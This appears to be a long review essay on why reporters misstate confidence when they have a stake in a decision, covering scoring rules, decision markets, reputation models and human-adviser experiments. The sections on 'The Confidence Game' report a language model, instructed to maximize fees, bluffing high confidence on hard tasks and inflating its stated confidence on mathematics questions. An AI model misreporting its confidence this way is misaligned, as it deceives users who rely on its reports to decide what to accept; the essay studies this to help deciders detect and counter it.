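The size of the distortion depends on the scoring rule. Under the logarithmic score, the same stake distorts a confident report less than an uncertain one, because the curvature is β/(p(1 − p)), which rises from 4β at a belief of 0.5 to about 11β at 0.9.

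Boutilier also considers keeping the decision rule secret. He concludes that this reduces the motive to misreport but doesn't remove it, because the reporter can still guess where the threshold is. Suppose the threshold is 0.4, but the reporter knows only that it is somewhere between 0.3 and 0.5, with every value equally likely. With γ/β at 0.09, the reporter now gains from lying only for beliefs above about 0.19, instead of 0.1, and the decider's loss falls from 0.045 to about 0.023. But reporters who believe between 0.4 and 0.5, and who were honest when they knew the threshold, now say 0.5 to be sure of reaching it.

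### Why every useful rule leaves a motive

No acceptance rule that uses the report can make honesty the best policy if reporters can hold any belief and the decider can't offset their stake.

Take two beliefs that are 0.1 apart. A reporter with the lower belief loses 0.01β by stating the higher one. Honesty is its best policy only if the higher report raises the expected value from acceptance by at most 0.01β, so the chance of acceptance can rise by at most 0.01β/γ between the two. With γ/β at 0.09, this limit is about 0.11. Ten such steps lead from a report of 0 to a report of 1 and allow a total rise of 1.1, which would be more than enough to take the chance of acceptance from 0 to 1.

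But the condition must also hold for beliefs that are 0.01 apart. The penalty for a lie is then a hundred times smaller, so each step allows a rise of only 0.0011, and the hundred steps together allow 0.11. Steps of 0.001 allow a total rise of 0.011. As the steps shrink, the permitted total approaches zero, so the chance of acceptance can't rise at all. A smaller stake changes the figures but not the conclusion. By the same argument, the chance of acceptance can't fall as the report rises.

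Therefore, only an acceptance rule that ignores the report entirely removes the reporter's motive to distort it, so the decider can get honest reports from this reporter only by promising not to use them for the decision. In the running example, the best such rule accepts everything and earns the decider 0.10 more than always deferring, which is less than the 0.135 it gets by applying a naive threshold to distorted reports.

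Boutilier's compensation payments avoid this result by removing the stake, but that isn't always possible. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* assumes that someone else has already fixed the score, for instance in an AI model's training, and that the decider can't charge the model for acceptance, so the decider can change only the acceptance rule.

The argument doesn't apply to a penalty proportional to the distance between the report and the truth, because even a small step away from honesty would then bring a meaningful penalty. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* discusses this for a marketplace operator who might tamper with bids. If the penalty per unit of tampering exceeds the extra revenue it brings, the operator does best by leaving the bids alone. This penalty depends on the true bids. A decider who learns only whether an answer was right can't apply a similar one, because they don't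 know how far the report was from the true probability. Penalizing the distance from the outcome instead is linear scoring, which pushes reports to 0% or 100%.

### Reporters who want to be excused

Some reporters would rather someone else made the decision. An employee may want to hand off a tedious case, or a doctor may fear blame for a wrong diagnosis. Because these reporters gain from deferral, they have a reason to understate their confidence.

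Suppose the reporter gains γ when a case is deferred, with γ/β again at 0.09 and the threshold at 0.4. A reporter whose belief is above 0.4 can now get the case deferred by stating a number just below 0.4. This lowers its expected reward for accuracy by about β(p − 0.4)², which is less than γ for beliefs up to 0.7. The decider therefore wrongly defers every case where the reporter's belief is between 0.4 and 0.7, although these answers would be right 55% of the time. Deferring them loses 0.15 per case on 30% of the cases, or 0.045 overall, the same as before.

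The two stakes have the same effect at this size but not at larger ones. With inflation, the decider at worst accepts everything, which still earns it 0.10 more than always deferring. If every reporter wants badly enough to be excused, the decider defers everything and earns nothing above that baseline. Once γ/β exceeds 0.16, the decider does worse than it would by accepting everything, because too many good answers then fall below the threshold.

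Fear of blame differs slightly from a general wish to be excused, because the reporter is blamed only if the answer is wrong. Boutilier's model allows for this by letting the reporter's benefit from a decision depend on the outcome. Suppose the reporter loses 0.15β if its answer is accepted and turns out to be wrong. At a belief of 0.4, its expected blame is 0.6 × 0.15β = 0.09β, the same as the stake above. At a belief of 0.7, it is only 0.045β, too little to justify the lie. Under-reporting now stops at a belief of about 0.63, and the decider loses about 0.027.

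### When only acceptance reveals the outcome

So far, someone has always been able to score the report. The mayor can find out whether it rained wherever she holds her ceremony, and the calculations above assumed that someone eventually learns whether a deferred answer was right. But often nobody learns this. For example, if a company stops a software agent from carrying out a plan, it may never know whether the plan would have worked. Scoring only the accepted cases then gives the reporter a stake in the decision, even if it otherwise had none.

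Suppose the reporter cares only about its payment and receives a fixed amount minus its squared error if the decider accepts, and nothing if it defers. With ordinary scoring, the fixed amount has no effect on the best report. Here it determines which reporters want acceptance:

| Payment if accepted | Beliefs that seek acceptance | Decider's payoff above always deferring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 minus squared error | None | 0 |
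| 0.24 minus squared error | Below 0.4 and above 0.6 | 0.08 |
| 1 minus squared error | All | 0.10 |

Honest reports would earn the decider 0.18. In the first row, acceptance can only bring a penalty, so any reporter with some doubt avoids it. In the last row, the average payment from acceptance is positive for every reporter, so they all seek it.

The middle row sorts the doubtful cases the wrong way round. An honest reporter at 0.4 has an expected squared error of 0.24 and is therefore indifferent between acceptance and deferral. But a reporter who believes 0.1 can state 0.4 and expect a squared error of only 0.18, so it prefers acceptance. One who believes 0.5 expects a squared error of at least 0.25 and prefers deferral, although the decider would like to accept its answer. The reporter seeks acceptance in the cases that are easiest to predict. Della Penna describes a similar problem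 with advisers who care only about accuracy and steer the decider towards actions with predictable results.

Choosing between several options creates the same difficulty. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company that will invest in either solar or wind energy. The company runs a decision market, in which experts take turns revising public forecasts of how each option would turn out. Each expert earns the amount by which their revision improves the score. The company then picks the option with the higher forecast chance of profit and cancels the payments for the other one, as Robin Hanson suggested when he proposed such markets in 1999.

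The current forecasts give solar a two-thirds chance of profit and wind two-fifths. The last expert agrees about wind but thinks solar has only a one-third chance. If he says so, the company chooses wind, and he earns nothing because he hasn't improved the wind forecast. If he also claims that wind has no chance at all, the company chooses solar, and he expects to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast. Nobody will build the wind farm, so his false claim about it costs him nothing. The company gets a project with a one-third chance of profit instead of two-fifths, even though the expert has no interest in solar power and lied only to be paid for his correction.

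Chen and colleagues credit this to Othman and Sandholm, who showed in 2010 that a decider who picks an option deterministically can't make honesty the uniquely best policy even for a single expert. If two experts disagree only about an option that the decider will certainly not take, nothing that happens afterwards depends on their disagreement, so no payment can reward both of them for telling the truth. Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market can make honesty strictly best only if every option has some chance of being chosen, whatever the forecasts.

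The decider must also divide the score by the probability with which it chose the option. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If students know which questions he is likely to mark, they will neglect the others. If he might mark any question, and gives more weight to those he was less likely to pick, each student's expected grade is the same as if he had marked everything.

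In the running example, the decider could accept 5% of the cases with reports below 0.4 and multiply their scores by 20. The reporter's expected score is then the same as if the decider saw every outcome, so a reporter who cares only about its score will be honest. However, the decider loses 0.05 × 0.08 = 0.004 on average because it knowingly accepts some bad cases.

Accepting fewer bad cases makes the payments more extreme. A penalty that can reach $100 under ordinary scoring could reach $2,000 here, and $100,000 if the decider accepted only one bad case in a thousand. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) also objects that small probabilities make the rewards highly variable and expose the decider to large worst-case losses. A decider who needs only a recommendation may not have to randomize. Chen and colleagues show that such a decider can give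 a single expert a reason to name the best option if the decider doesn't also ask for an honest forecast of every alternative.

Randomizing solves only the problem of missing outcomes. Chen and colleagues assume that experts don't care which option the decider takes, whereas Boutilier assumes that they do care but that the decision doesn't affect what they are forecasting. A software agent that asks for permission to act may care about the decision and also be forecasting an outcome that depends on it. Reporting 0.4 instead of an honest lower number raises its chance of acceptance from 5% to 100%, a gain of 0.0855β if acceptance is worth 0.09β to it. Any agent with a belief between about 0.11 and 0.4 would still report 0.4.

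## Repeated dealings and reputation

Many reporters never receive a score for their stated confidence. A consultant charges the same fee whether or not her advice turns out well, and a company that sells access to an AI model earns money when customers use the model, even if its confidence is poorly calibrated. The hope of further business may be the only thing that keeps such reporters honest, since a decider who keeps getting bad results from accepting their answers will eventually stop accepting them.

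But the decider must be able to tell dishonesty from bad luck. In the running example, suppose a dishonest reporter states 40% whenever it believes less than that, to reach the threshold. Its beliefs in those cases average 20%, so it fails in 80% of them, while an honest reporter who states 40% fails 60% of the time. A decider who starts out thinking both kinds of reporter equally likely and judges only by outcomes should put the chance of dishonesty at 57% after one failure, and above 90% only after eight failures in a row.

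Honest reporters also have to worry about how a failure will look. Economists have known for decades that this worry can itself distort advice.

### Advisers who want to look good

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, study an expert who wants to seem well informed. ("Cheap talk" is the economists' term for statements that carry no direct penalty.) They find that the expert typically doesn't want to reveal what he observed, and that only part of his information gets through, even though his evaluator compares the advice with what happened.

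Suppose that one in ten patients with a certain symptom has a tumour. Half of all radiologists read scans correctly 90% of the time, while the others do no better than a coin toss. A radiologist who doesn't know which group she is in sees what looks like a tumour on a scan. Because tumours are rare, the chance that the patient has one is only 21%. If the hospital assumes that radiologists report what they see, a correct report raises its estimate that she is in the better group from 50% to 64%, and a wrong one lowers it to 17%. On average, the hospital's estimate will be 26% if she reports a tumour and 54% if she reports a healthy patient. So she reports a healthy patient, as does every colleague in her position, and a hospital that understands this learns nothing from their reports.

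Letting the adviser state a probability might not solve the problem. *Professional Advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 1999) models an expert who can choose from as many messages as he likes. Even in the most informative equilibrium (a pattern of behaviour that nobody can improve on by changing only their own part), he uses at most two messages. He can credibly convey the direction of his information but not its strength. A decider with a threshold of 0.8 needs to know whether an adviser is 60% or 95% sure, but this result roughly implies that she can learn only which way he leans.

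Concern for reputation can even end the business. *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) illustrates this with a car mechanic. Suppose dishonest mechanics always replace the engine. An honest mechanic who replaces a worn-out engine then risks looking dishonest, so he is tempted to do a cheap repair instead. Customers who foresee this stay away, and without customers he can't show that he is honest.

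*When is Reputation Bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2002) traces the problem to two conditions. Customers can stay away, and anything the mechanic could do to attract them might also make him look like a bad mechanic. Ely and Välimäki add that the parties can avoid the loss when they all have long-run interests, which a passing motorist doesn't.

### The Confidence Game

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) applies these ideas to an AI agent that reports its confidence to a user. The agent earns a fee whenever the user accepts, whether or not it succeeds. It has the same incentive to win acceptance as in the one-shot case, but no payment for accuracy to offset it. Only the prospect of the next fee might keep the agent from overstating its confidence.

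The game has two rounds. In each, the agent receives a task that is either easy or hard for it. With the figures used in the experiments, it succeeds on 85% of easy tasks and 15% of hard ones. It knows which kind it has, and reports either high or low confidence. The user then accepts and pays a fee of 0.1, or defers, which here means doing the task herself. That costs her 0.5 in effort and always succeeds. A completed task is worth 1 to her, so accepting brings 0.9 after a success and −0.1 after a failure, while deferring brings 0.5. The formula for the deferral threshold gives

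(0.5 + 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.6.

If she could see which tasks were easy, she would accept those and do the hard ones herself.

The agent has two traits that the user can't observe, honesty and ability. An honest agent always reports truthfully, while a strategic agent reports whatever will earn it the most. An able agent finds 80% of tasks easy, and a less able one only 20%. The user starts with a probability for each trait and revises both by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. She always sees the agent's report, but she learns whether the agent succeeded only if she accepted rather than deferred.

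A success can raise a user's belief that an agent is able while lowering her belief that it is honest. Suppose she initially puts each belief at 50%, and strategic agents always report high confidence. If she accepts a high-confidence report and the agent succeeds, her belief that it is able rises to 75%, but her belief that it is honest falls to 46% because honest agents report high confidence only half the time. If the agent fails, her belief that it is able falls to 36% and her belief that it is honest falls to 13%.

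### Why honesty unravels

In the second round, a strategic agent has no future fee to protect, so it reports high confidence whatever the task. The user knows this and accepts only if enough agents are honest or able. If half of agents are honest and half are able, independently, tasks reported with high confidence succeed 62% of the time, which is just enough for her to accept.

The agent has more reason to report honestly in the first round, because it has something to lose, but this doesn't guarantee honesty. Suppose that all agents, even strategic ones, report honestly in that round and that the user knows it. She then takes every high report to mean an easy task. Easy tasks fail 15% of the time, so she attributes a failure to bad luck and doesn't think any worse of the agent. A strategic agent with a hard task can therefore bluff by reporting high confidence, and it faces no penalty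 if it fails.

An agent who honestly reports low confidence loses the fee and also reveals that the task was hard, which happens more often to less able agents. If the user starts with even odds that the agent is able, her belief falls to 20% after a low report and rises to 80% after a high one. At 20%, she won't accept even a high report in the second round. An agent with a hard task therefore earns both fees by bluffing and neither by being honest. Strategic agents bluff, so the user can no longer believe that every high report is honest.

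To prove the first-round result, Arghal and colleagues assume that the players avoid any second-round equilibrium that leaves both worse off than another available one. This rules out, for example, a user who refuses every report when accepting the high ones would benefit both. Without this assumption, honest reporting can survive in contrived cases. The user would have to stop accepting after a high report and continue after a low one, so that the agent loses in the second round exactly what it gained in the first. Even then, the agent does equally well with either report and has no incentive to be honest, so the result doesn't depend much on the assumption.

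### How much failure a reputation can survive

Once the user expects bluffing, a failure counts against the agent. How much it matters depends on the agent's reputation beforehand. Arghal and colleagues divide the reputations that are good enough for the user to accept a high report into three regions, according to what would happen next if strategic agents bluffed on every hard task:

| Region | Next high report after a success | Next high report after a failure | When the agent bluffs on every hard task |
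|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | User accepts | User accepts | Always |
| Fragile | User accepts | User defers | If the current fee is worth more than 85% of the next |
| Exposed | User defers | User defers | If the current fee is worth more than the next |

An agent that the user considers 90% likely to be honest and 50% likely to be able is in the robust region. A failed bluff lowers the 90% to 57%, but she still accepts the agent's next high report. The agent can therefore bluff on every hard task, however much it cares about the future, so reputation does not restrain the agents she trusts most.

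With even odds on both traits, the agent is in the fragile region. If it bluffs on a hard task, it earns the current fee but has an 85% chance of failing and losing the next one. A low report earns nothing now but secures the next fee, because only honest agents ever report low. Bluffing is more profitable if the current fee is worth more than 0.85 times the next.

A more patient agent in this region can't bluff every time, but it can't stop entirely either, because the user would then attribute failures to bad luck again and bluffing would carry no penalty. It therefore bluffs on about 65% of hard tasks when the user gives even odds. More patience doesn't lower this rate and only changes how often the user gives the agent another chance in the second round.

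With the experiments' figures, the exposed region is an unusual, thin strip around agents that the user thinks are 85% likely to be honest but only 2.5% likely to be able. Honest agents with so little ability rarely have an easy task, so a high report alone lowers the user's trust, and even a success doesn't fully restore it.

Reputation usually depends on the user noticing that reports of high confidence fail too often, and two rounds are too few for that. Arghal and colleagues reply that the second round can represent all future business, because an agent always weighs the current fee against the reputation that brings later ones. This describes the agent's choice fairly, but it doesn't establish that the same agents would bluff as often against a user who has a record of a hundred results.

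A longer relationship needn't make reputation more effective, however. *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2023) studies a player who can erase the record of his own actions at a low cost. The player behaves well at least some of the time until his record is long and clean enough to benefit him, but if he plays for long enough, he gets little more than the lowest payoff others could have held him to. An agent in the Confidence Game can't erase a failure, but it can keep one off the record by reporting confidence low enough that the user defers.

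### Hiding an easy task

An agent never benefits from reporting low confidence on an easy task if the user accepts only high reports. The agent might be tempted to do so because a deferred task can't fail on the record. But this would help only if the user treated a low report at least as well as a high one, and so interpreted the reports in reverse.

Honest agents always report high confidence on easy tasks, so to reverse the meaning of a report, strategic agents would have to report high confidence more often on hard tasks than on easy ones. Arghal and colleagues show that the difference must be at least h / (1 − h), where h is the probability the user assigns to the agent being honest. If h is 0.2, the difference must be at least 25 percentage points. If h is above 0.5, it would have to exceed 100 points, which is impossible, so strategic agents can reverse the meaning of a report only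 if they outnumber the honest ones.

Such equilibria exist. In all of them, strategic agents report low confidence on every easy task and high confidence on some hard ones, so under-reporting always occurs alongside bluffing. A real market for advice seems unlikely to settle into this pattern. Employees and doctors can have a much simpler reason to under-report, which is that they want someone else to take the case.

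### A language model in the agent's role

Arghal and colleagues then put gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025, in the agent's position. The prompt described the game and the user's current beliefs, and stated whether the model's chance of success was 85% or 15%, so the model couldn't misreport out of ignorance. The tests crossed 25 combinations of beliefs about honesty and ability with four weights on the current fee. Each of these 100 settings had 20 easy and 20 hard tasks, for a total of 4,000 trials, and all but one produced a valid report.

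The model reported high confidence on 98% of the easy tasks. It also reported high confidence on 56% of the hard tasks, even though it had information showing that it would probably fail them.

The prompt also told the model that it was a strategic agent, that a strategic agent's signal need not match the truth, and that it should choose the signal that would maximize its fees. The 56% therefore measures how a model pursues fees when instructed to, not how often models in ordinary use misstate their confidence. Arghal and colleagues cite other research in which training on human feedback led models to manipulate and flatter users, but their own experiment doesn't test whether training gives a model any such motive.

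Given those instructions, the surprising thing is how often the model told the truth. The table compares its rate of bluffing on hard tasks with the equilibrium, for the 16 combinations of beliefs at which the user would accept a high report:

| Weight on the current fee | 5% | 25% | 45% | 65% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust region, equilibrium | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Robust region, model | 55% | 64% | 58% | 75% |
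| Fragile region, equilibrium | 57% | 57% | 57% | 100% |
| Fragile region, model | 57% | 59% | 53% | 69% |

The averages in the fragile region at the lower weights match closely partly by coincidence. The equilibrium rate there varies from 14% to 93% depending on what the user believes, while the model's rate stayed between 52% and 62%. The model bluffed more once the current fee mattered enough, as the theory predicts for a fragile reputation. But it also did so when its reputation was robust, where the weight should make no difference.

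The model's forecasts partly explain this. Before choosing a report, it had to estimate the fees that each would bring. When the user was certain to accept a high report, the model put the chance of acceptance at 68% on average. In the robust region, it expected only 44% of the next fee, although it was going to receive all of it. When its estimates favoured one report, it chose that report 95% of the time. The model seems to have bluffed less than it profitably could because it underestimated the user's trust, not because it was reluctant to bluff.

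That explanation holds only for this prompt. In another version, the model had to estimate how likely the user was to accept each report, and most of the income it gave up came from not acting on its own estimates. The wording also affected how often the model bluffed. Across the five versions for which Arghal and colleagues report a rate, it bluffed on 56% to 86% of hard tasks, and the headline figure is the lowest of the five. They left out a sixth version, which didn't say what the user wanted, because the model often assumed that a dishonest agent must report the opposite of the truth.

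### The same incentive on real questions

Outside a constructed game, nobody can tell a model its true chance of success. Arghal and colleagues therefore also gave gpt-oss-120b multiple-choice mathematics questions and let it judge its own chance of success. The model answered each question under both of two prompts and could state any confidence from 0 to 1. One prompt asked only for an answer and a confidence. The other presented the question as the first round of the game, again with the instruction to maximize fees. This produced 1,088 pairs of answers, covering 478 different questions.

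| | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 0.822 | 0.858 |
| Share of answers right | 0.726 | 0.665 |
| Overconfidence gap | 0.096 | 0.192 |
| Average confidence when right minus average when wrong | 0.285 | 0.139 |
| Share right when stated confidence was 0.90 or more | 0.868 | 0.740 |

The overconfidence gap doubled, but inflated reports account for only about a third of the increase. Stated confidence rose by 3.5 points, while accuracy fell by 6.1. Arghal and colleagues couldn't establish why the model answered less accurately inside the game. Accuracy fell by about as much when they shortened the prompt, lifted the limit on answer length or removed the instruction to reason about the user. The doubled gap therefore overstates the effect of incentives on honesty.

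The loss of discrimination matters more to a decider. The model was on average 28.5 points more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones when asked plainly, but 13.9 points more confident in the game. More than half of its reports in the game were exactly 1.0, and relabelling can't separate answers that share the same report.

Stated confidences of 0.90 or more averaged about 0.98 under both prompts, so they looked the same to a decider. But the answers given with that confidence were right 87% of the time when the model answered plainly and 74% of the time in the game. A decider with a threshold of 0.8 should accept the plain answers and defer the ones from the game.

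### What the bluffing costs the user

Arghal and colleagues also estimate how much the model's behaviour in the first experiment would harm a user. They measure this harm against what she would gain from using an honest agent instead of doing everything herself. A naive user, who takes reports at face value, loses 68% of that gain on average. Even a user who knows exactly how often strategic agents bluff cannot avoid 71% of this loss, or about 48% of the gain. Only users who are too trusting lose the additional 20%.

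A single round shows where the split comes from. Suppose every agent is strategic, reports high confidence on all easy tasks and bluffs on 56% of hard ones. Accepting an easy task is worth 0.25 more to the user than doing it herself, and accepting a hard one is worth 0.45 less. Her average gain per task is then:

| Share of tasks that are easy | Honest agent | Bluffing agent, naive user | Bluffing agent, user who knows the bluffing rate |
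|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.200 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| 50% | 0.125 | −0.001 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.050 | −0.152 | 0 |

A user who knows the bluffing rate knows how good high reports are on average, but not which ones are bluffs, so she can only accept them all or defer them all. When 80% of tasks are easy, she should still accept them all, so knowing the rate doesn't help her. When only 20% are easy, knowing the rate saves her from a large loss, but she has to give up the easy tasks too. In both cases, she can't recover the value she would have gained from reports that differed between easy and hard tasks.

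Because these losses come from hard tasks, more able agents do less damage. If all agents are strategic, the naive user is better off without an agent unless at least 64% of them are able. Even if they are all able, she still loses 36% of the gain. But when more than 73% of strategic agents are able, a suspicious user who knows the bluffing rate but misjudges who she is dealing with does worse on average than the naive user, because she turns down too many good offers.

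These percentages are imprecise. The experiment measured only first-round reports, so the calculation assumes that strategic agents always bluff in the second round, which accounts for about two thirds of the naive user's loss. It also applies the rate measured for an able agent to less able ones. When Arghal and colleagues tested a less able agent on some of the cases, using a different prompt, it bluffed 11 percentage points less often. But with the prompt that produced the most bluffing, the naive user would have lost 85% of the gain instead of 68%.

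No people took part in any of this. The user is a formula that applies Bayes' rule without error and never accepts a doubtful case just to find out how good the agent is. A real user might accept such a case to test the agent, or might fail to notice a run of bad results.

*Position* (Doula, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) also treats an AI system's stated uncertainty as a strategic signal in repeated dealings, and it provides some evidence on real users. In its pilot study, 180 participants decided whether to accept or check an AI's recommendations. They were scored on these decisions and told after each item whether the AI had been right. With this feedback and scoring, they checked more often, and blind acceptance of wrong recommendations fell by roughly half. However, they had an advantage over the user in the Confidence Game because they learned the outcome of every case, not only of those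 they accepted.

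## Evidence from advisers, forecasters and other experts

Advisers often sound surer than their results justify, but that alone doesn't prove that they deliberately exaggerate. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) attribute part of this overconfidence to sincere error, since advisers overrate their own judgement as other people do. They also cite recent research suggesting that some advisers knowingly overstate their confidence because they expect to be rewarded for it or penalised for admitting doubt. A reliability table can't separate these two causes, so the most informative experiments compare what people say in private with what they say to somebody whose decision matters to them.

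### Private judgement and public advice

In *Strategically Overconfident (To a Fault)*, Van Zant (2021) ran four experiments of this kind with workers recruited online. In three of them, every participant gave both a private and a public judgement.

In one experiment, 362 participants saw a year of monthly prices for an unnamed company, predicted whether the share price would be above or below a given level a month later, and stated a confidence between 50% and 100%. They first did this as advisers. A client would see their confidence and could pay a small fee to learn their prediction. Each sale earned the adviser a ticket in a $50 raffle. They then judged the same shares again in private, and this time they earned tickets for accuracy under a version of the Brier score.

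Half of the advisers stated the chance that they could accurately tell the client where the price would be, and the other half stated the chance that the price would be where they predicted. The two numbers should be the same, but the first wording draws attention to the adviser's competence.

In the next experiment, all 220 participants used the wording about competence, but only half earned tickets for sales. A further experiment, with 360 people, replaced shares with photographs. Participants guessed the weight of each person pictured by giving a range that should contain the true weight 90% of the time, so a narrower range expressed more confidence. They knew somebody might later judge their expertise from these ranges, and half could earn up to $10 for seeming expert.

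Van Zant measured overconfidence as the confidence a participant stated beyond what her accuracy would predict. The table gives the average gap between public and private overconfidence, divided by the standard deviation of that gap across participants:

| Task | Condition | Public minus private |
|---|---|---|
| Share prices | Wording about the adviser's competence | 0.35 |
| Share prices | Wording about the price | 0.12 |
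| Share prices | Paid for each sale | 0.49 |
| Share prices | Not paid for sales | −0.18 |
| Weights | Paid for seeming expert | 0.15 |
| Weights | Not paid for seeming expert | −0.11 |

Only the gaps of 0.35, 0.49 and 0.15 are statistically significant. If the individual gaps follow a bell curve, a figure of 0.49 means about 69% of people were more overconfident in public than in private, and a figure of 0.15 means about 56% were.

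People therefore overstated their confidence when they stood to gain from looking competent, not merely because they had an audience. In the one experiment that varied the question's wording, they did so only when it reminded them that someone would judge them. Advisers who weren't paid for sales had the same opportunity to be helpful, but if anything they stated slightly less confidence than in private. This is evidence against the idea that advisers exaggerate because they think a definite answer is more useful to the client.

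Participants saw a table of how many points each report would earn before they gave their private judgements about shares. Danz and colleagues found that this kind of information pulls reports towards 50%, so the private reports may have been too low and the public ones honest. But the table can't explain why the gap appeared only in some conditions, because participants also saw it in the conditions without a significant gap. Van Zant also found a gap among business students who gave their private judgements first and were not paid for accuracy.

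A private report is also a poor benchmark if the incentive has already changed the belief. In an experiment by Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020), people who expected to have to persuade others were more likely to overestimate their own performance. When they could gather information about their performance, they searched in ways that produced more flattering results, and their higher confidence then made them more persuasive. Such people report the same confidence in public and in private, so comparing the two would miss the effect of the incentive.

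Van Zant looked for such self-deception and found little. Neither the wording about competence nor the payment for sales had a significant effect on the private judgements that followed. In the weight experiment, however, people whom Van Zant paid for seeming expert were also somewhat more overconfident in private, though the effect was just short of significance (p = 0.078). The gap of 0.15 may therefore understate the payment's effect.

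### When overconfidence costs the adviser business

Clients can respond to overconfident advice by no longer buying it. In an experiment with 216 other participants, Van Zant tested whether this works. Some participants advised a client over ten rounds, while the rest made the same predictions in private. After each round, all participants learned whether their prediction had been right, and the advisers also learned whether the client had bought it.

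The client was in fact an algorithm, which Van Zant derived from the choices of real participants. In the first round, each extra percentage point of confidence raised the odds of a sale by 5%. In later rounds, confidence in a correct prediction didn't affect the next sale, but each extra point of confidence in a wrong one lowered the odds of the next sale by 5%. For example, if an adviser had an even chance of the next sale after stating 70% confidence in a wrong prediction, stating 80% would have cut that chance to about 37%.

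Participants were right only 53% of the time, so advisers regularly lost business by stating high confidence. Even so, advisers were more overconfident than the private group by 0.23 standard deviations on average, and by 0.34 in the tenth round. After a wrong prediction, people in the private group became slightly less overconfident, while advisers didn't change. The difference between these reactions isn't quite significant (p = 0.085), but advisers showed no sign of learning faster, although they had more reason to.

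The advisers may not have noticed the penalty, so this result doesn't show that advisers exaggerate whatever the penalty. The client's choices were partly random, there were only ten rounds, and nobody told the advisers why they had lost a sale. Van Zant also looked at advisers who happened to see a clearer pattern. Those for whom overconfident mistakes and lost sales had a correlation above 0.4 were still more overconfident than the private group. Only 16 advisers had seen a correlation above 0.5, too few to draw any conclusion about them.

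Feedback is usually worse outside the laboratory. An adviser may wait months to learn whether a forecast was right, and a client who has lost faith in her may politely cite the cost instead. The agent in the Confidence Game knows exactly how a failure will affect its reputation, but Van Zant's advisers would have had to infer this from a handful of sales, and apparently they couldn't.

### Competing for a client

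In *Neural computations underpinning the strategic management of influence in advice giving*, Hertz, Palminteri and colleagues (2017) had two advisers compete for a client who was looking for a coin in a black or a white urn. Each round, the client first chose which adviser to follow. Both advisers then saw a grid of black and white squares for half a second. The share of black squares was the probability that the coin was in the black urn. Each adviser named an urn and gave one of five levels of confidence, and everyone saw both pieces of advice and the result.

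In a game with a computerized rival and client, about 120 people stated more confidence than the squares justified, and they overstated it more in rounds when the client had chosen the rival. The overall overstatement was large, at 1.56 standard deviations, but the difference between being ignored and being chosen was only 0.28.

Hertz and colleagues didn't ask for private beliefs, so the larger figure could reflect honest mistakes. People had only half a second to judge the grid, and they may have misread it or used the scale differently. The smaller figure is better evidence of strategy, because there is no obvious reason why people would misread the squares more when a client has just passed them over.

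The advisers were most overconfident when they had recently done better than their rival and the client ignored them anyway. Hertz and colleagues found this pattern in all four versions of the experiment, including one in which real people played all three roles. They paid online participants for being chosen but gave those in the laboratory and the brain scanner a fixed sum, so people seem to want to be chosen even when it doesn't earn them money. *Blend in or stand out* (2022), a later study with a similar task, reports replicating earlier results.

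In this study, the advisers who had lost the client's attention exaggerated their confidence most, whereas the Confidence Game predicts nearly the opposite because its most trusted agents have the most freedom to bluff. Ignoring an overconfident adviser may therefore lead her to inflate her reports even more. But about a third of the participants tended to state more confidence when the client had chosen them.

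Radzevick and Moore (2011), in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, separated the effect of competition from that of selling. Some of their advisers competed with other sellers, while others each had a single customer. Both groups were overconfident, which helped them sell, but competition increased their overconfidence. According to a press report on Moore's research, reposted by the blog Crossing Wall Street as *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*, advisers in the market gave increasingly precise answers as the game went on. Buyers began to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but their preference for confidence outweighed this.

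Competition can also make people understate their confidence. In *Self-Confidence and Strategic Behavior*, Charness, Rustichini and van de Ven (2013) had participants take an IQ test and tell each other how well they thought they had done. Participants then decided whether to enter a two-person contest in which the higher score won. They rarely entered against someone who had stated more confidence than they had stated themselves. Men inflated their stated confidence when they gained from deterring a rival, and both men and women lowered theirs when they gained from encouraging the rival to enter.

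Sincere overconfidence can't explain why the reports shifted in whichever direction was rewarded, though Charness and colleagues acknowledge that the strategy may be unconscious. They also suggest that people may carry confident talk over from familiar situations where it works to similar ones where it doesn't. That would fit Van Zant's advisers, who kept exaggerating when it lost them sales.

### Whether listeners punish confident mistakes

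Such a habit would make sense if listeners usually reward confidence. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) tested when they do so. Participants estimated people's weights from photographs of the head and shoulders, received an estimate from an adviser who had supposedly seen the whole body, and could then revise their own. The advisers were fictional, so the researchers could set confidence and accuracy independently. Confident advisers claimed about 95% certainty and unconfident ones about 30%. Half of each kind were right five times in a row and the rest were wrong every time.

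In the first experiment, 184 participants saw the correct weight after each of these five rounds. They later rated their adviser's credibility from 1 to 5:

| | Confident adviser | Doubtful adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 4.00 | 3.67 |
| Always wrong | 2.23 | 2.84 |

So listeners do rate advisers lower for confident mistakes when they can see the mistakes. Tenney and colleagues had earlier found that errors hurt the credibility of hypothetical eyewitnesses more if the witnesses had sounded sure. But people still used advice from advisers they had rated poorly. On five more photographs, where the adviser gave no confidence and participants no longer learned the answer, participants moved about halfway towards the estimate of an adviser who had been wrong every time. Whether that adviser had been confident or doubtful made no significant difference.

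In a second experiment with 377 people, Sah and colleagues varied how easily participants could check the adviser. Some received free feedback on the adviser's accuracy after each photograph and some received none. The rest could buy it for one lottery ticket, when a perfect estimate earned only two. The table gives the average share of the distance towards the adviser's estimate that participants moved:

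| Feedback on accuracy | Confident adviser | Doubtful adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| For sale | 0.77 | 0.54 |

The difference between the columns could easily be due to chance when people received free feedback. Without free feedback, people followed the confident adviser almost completely and could not tell that half of these advisers were always wrong.

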